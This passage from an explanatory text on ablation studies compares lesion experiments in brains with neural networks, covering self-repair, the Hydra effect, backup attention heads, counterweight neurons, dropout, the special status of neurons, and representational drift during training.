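In the moth simulation, relearning hid the effects of damage. When Delahunt and colleagues damaged about 25 percent of the receptor cells, the output cell's response to an odour fell to about 70 percent of normal. Five puffs of the odour, each with a reward, brought it back to normal on average. The damaged cells had not recovered. The reward released a chemical that briefly made them more active, and this strengthened their connections to later cells, which could then respond to the weaker signal.

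An experimenter who tested the moth only after this training might conclude that a quarter of the receptor cells were unnecessary. Lashley partly avoided this mistake by counting errors during relearning, but he could not measure what had changed in the week before relearning began. A network with frozen weights cannot recover in this way. This difference weakens the warning from Lashley's experiments, because some of what looked like distributed storage in rats may have been recovery.

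### Self-repair within a single run

A network with frozen weights can still compensate for an ablation, because its later layers receive different inputs and so produce different outputs. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a language model with seven billion weights, using 1,209 factual prompts. Each layer of the model adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which determines the score of every possible next token. The researchers could therefore calculate how much an attention layer added directly to the answer's score. They then replaced that layer's output with its output for a different prompt and measured how far the score fell.

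The researchers expected ablating a layer to lower the score by at least as much as the layer had added, since later layers also lost an input. For most layers, the score fell by less. In the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the loss, so ablating a layer that added 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

Part of the compensation for the ablated attention layer came from another attention layer, which increased its contribution. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The rest came from late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but lowered it less after the ablation.

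Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, but it was partial and very uneven. Self-repair for the same head could range from almost nothing on one token to more than the head's whole contribution on another.

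Some of this compensation comes from the way the model rescales the residual stream. Before calculating the final scores, the model divides the stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes the remaining score 2 percent larger. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's contribution on average, but they regard the figure as rough.

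Another part of the repair comes from neurons that partly cancel the head's effect even in the intact model. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of one head's contribution in more than 40 percent of cases, but which neuron did so varied with the prompt. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16 percent of tokens.

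### Repair or a standing counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that had a large effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal from these main neurons in steps. On their scale, λ is 1 for the normal activation, −1 for the activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 halfway between. The contribution of a later neuron to the verdict was close to a straight line,

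E = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the neuron contributes when the main signal is neutral, and γ measures how it responds to that signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model the neuron contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it opposes the right verdict. With the main signal neutral it contributes 1, and with the signal reversed it contributes 4. An experimenter who compared only the intact and ablated models might think that the neuron had switched on to repair the damage, although it followed the same rule throughout.

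Of the 81 later neurons and directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights with a negative slope. The strength of the response correlated with how well the weights connected the two neurons, so researchers may be able to predict some compensation before ablating anything.

The same experiment provides evidence that single neurons can matter. In Llama-3-8B, swapping one neuron's activation between true and false statements cut the model's combined margin for the right verdicts by 53 percent. The swap reverses the neuron's signal, which should do about twice as much damage as neutralising it if the effects add up. Neutralising the neuron would then cut the margin by about 26 percent, still far more than in an evenly spread code. Neurons that predict hallucinations had much weaker effects, possibly because those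 models were answering questions rather than judging whether statements were true.

### Backups that single ablations miss

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of an ablation's effect self-repair can hide, using a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", the model has to continue with "Mary". Three attention heads play a large part in supplying the name. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight other heads take over. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate ablations would suggest.

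In the intact model, a completely dormant backup looks the same as an irrelevant head, whether a researcher measures its activation, its gradient or the effect of removing it. Gong and colleagues therefore removed each head from the intact model and then from a model without the three main heads, and looked for heads whose removal had a larger effect the second time. This method ranked a true backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score based on the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit and found that seven followed their straight-line rule, all acting as counterweights. So at least some of the supposed backups may have been opposing the answer before the ablation instead of lying dormant.

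Layers also counteract one another in an intact network. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added in five of seven model families. The average similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means exact opposites. If the two outputs are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more, while cancelling the output could make the next layer push in the same direction. GPT-2 has backup heads but does not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot account for all self-repair.

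Self-repair strengthens the warning in one respect, because researchers may wrongly dismiss a part when the network compensates for its removal. But the warning is mainly about neurons whose removal causes a large, specific deficit. Self-repair would make such a deficit smaller, so it cannot explain why the deficit is large.

### The pressure to spread

Brain cells die throughout life and fire irregularly, so an animal that kept each important memory in one cell would constantly risk losing it. Natural selection would therefore tend to favour codes that survive damage. In the moth simulation, adding inhibitory cells alongside the excitatory ones gave some protection, because an injury then weakened both kinds of signal and the losses partly cancelled. With seven inhibitory cells for every five excitatory ones, retraining could make up for about 30 percent damage, compared with 8 percent without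 inhibitory cells. But adding them also made the response to an odour stand out less from background activity.

The neurons of an artificial network do not die, so it would gain nothing from this kind of protection unless training simulated failures, as dropout does. Suppose a readout should equal 1, and training switches off each neuron half of the time and doubles the output of the rest to keep the average the same. If one neuron supplies the whole readout, the result is always 0 or 2, and the average squared error is 1. If *n* neurons supply equal shares, their errors partly cancel, and the average squared error is

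1/n.

It falls to 0.1 with ten neurons and 0.01 with a hundred, so training favours spreading the readout across many neurons. This fits the findings of Zhou and colleagues, whose image networks depended less on single neurons when trained with dropout.

Without dropout, the analogy with brains loses one of its main justifications. However, McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so other causes can also make a network compensate for ablation. They suggest that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would favor robustness, but they did not test this. Superposition can also lead networks to spread features over several neurons.

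### Why neurons have a special status

A network applies its nonlinear rule to each neuron's sum separately, so neurons differ from arbitrary mixtures of neurons.

Suppose two neurons have sums of 2 and −2, and the rule replaces negative numbers with zero. Their activations are then 2 and 0. The same sums could be described by their total, 0, and their difference, 4. Applying the rule to those numbers would change nothing, because neither is negative, and they would still give the original 2 and −2. So the result depends on which quantities the rule acts on, and in a network it acts on each neuron's sum. A neuron can output zero for weak signals and a positive number for strong ones, so training may align some features with single neurons.

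The residual stream is also a list of numbers, but no such rule acts on each number separately. Layers read the stream through weighted sums and add their outputs to it. If one layer writes (3, 4) and a later layer reads with weights (1, 2), the result is 3 + 8 = 11. Rotating both lists by a right angle gives (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), and the result is still 8 + 3 = 11. Applying the same rotation to everything that reads from or writes to the stream would change what each position holds but not the model's behaviour. The architecture therefore gives no single position a special meaning. Training may still favour some positions, because common training methods adjust each weight separately.

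This weakens the warning for neurons and strengthens it for single positions in the residual stream. It also shows a limit of the classic theories of distributed memory. The matrix memory is linear, so before any threshold is applied, a single unit is no more special than a mixture of units, much as in the residual stream. Brain cells have thresholds, so in this respect they are more like network neurons than like parts of a hologram.

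### Neurons that change jobs during training

In brains, the cells that represent something can change over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Wilam looked for a similar effect in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes computer programs (*Representational drift in a code model*, 2026). He followed 169 elements of the Python language, such as the "for" loop, as the model trained on two trillion tokens. At each stage, he used his calibrated concept profiles to select the 5 percent of neurons that responded most strongly to each element.

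For 16 of the elements, he could also test tokens that the grammar largely determines, such as the colon after a "for" statement. The model's performance on these tokens settled within the first 4 percent of training, but its reliance on the selected neurons kept growing. Early in training, removing those neurons raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than removing random ones did. The difference was 0.25 nats at the 4 percent point and 0.40 nats at the end. An extra 0.40 nats reduces the probability the model typically assigns to the right token by a third.

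The set of neurons selected for each of the 169 elements was still changing at the end, although more slowly than before. Only 14 percent of the neurons selected at the 4 percent point remained in the final sets. Removing the old set from the finished model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons, a difference Wilam could not statistically distinguish from zero. The uncertainty range extended to 0.42, so some of the old neurons may still have mattered.

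Neurons that left a set were also more likely than comparable neurons to rejoin it later (57 percent versus 17 percent). Wilam thinks the best explanation is that many different sets can do the same job and that training moves the model among them. Similarly, before a mouse forms a fear memory, many cells in its amygdala could probably end up holding it.

Drift does not affect tests on a finished network, because its weights no longer change. But it is another reason for caution when using a list of neurons from one stage of training to interpret a later one. How fast such a list goes out of date probably depends on which neurons it contains. Wilam's sets each contained 7,373 neurons, chosen for their responses rather than their effects. He cites a study of verb agreement by Yao and colleagues in which the number of important neurons fell from 555 to a few dozen, which then mostly kept their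 role. Most subjects also kept the same entity cell through further training.
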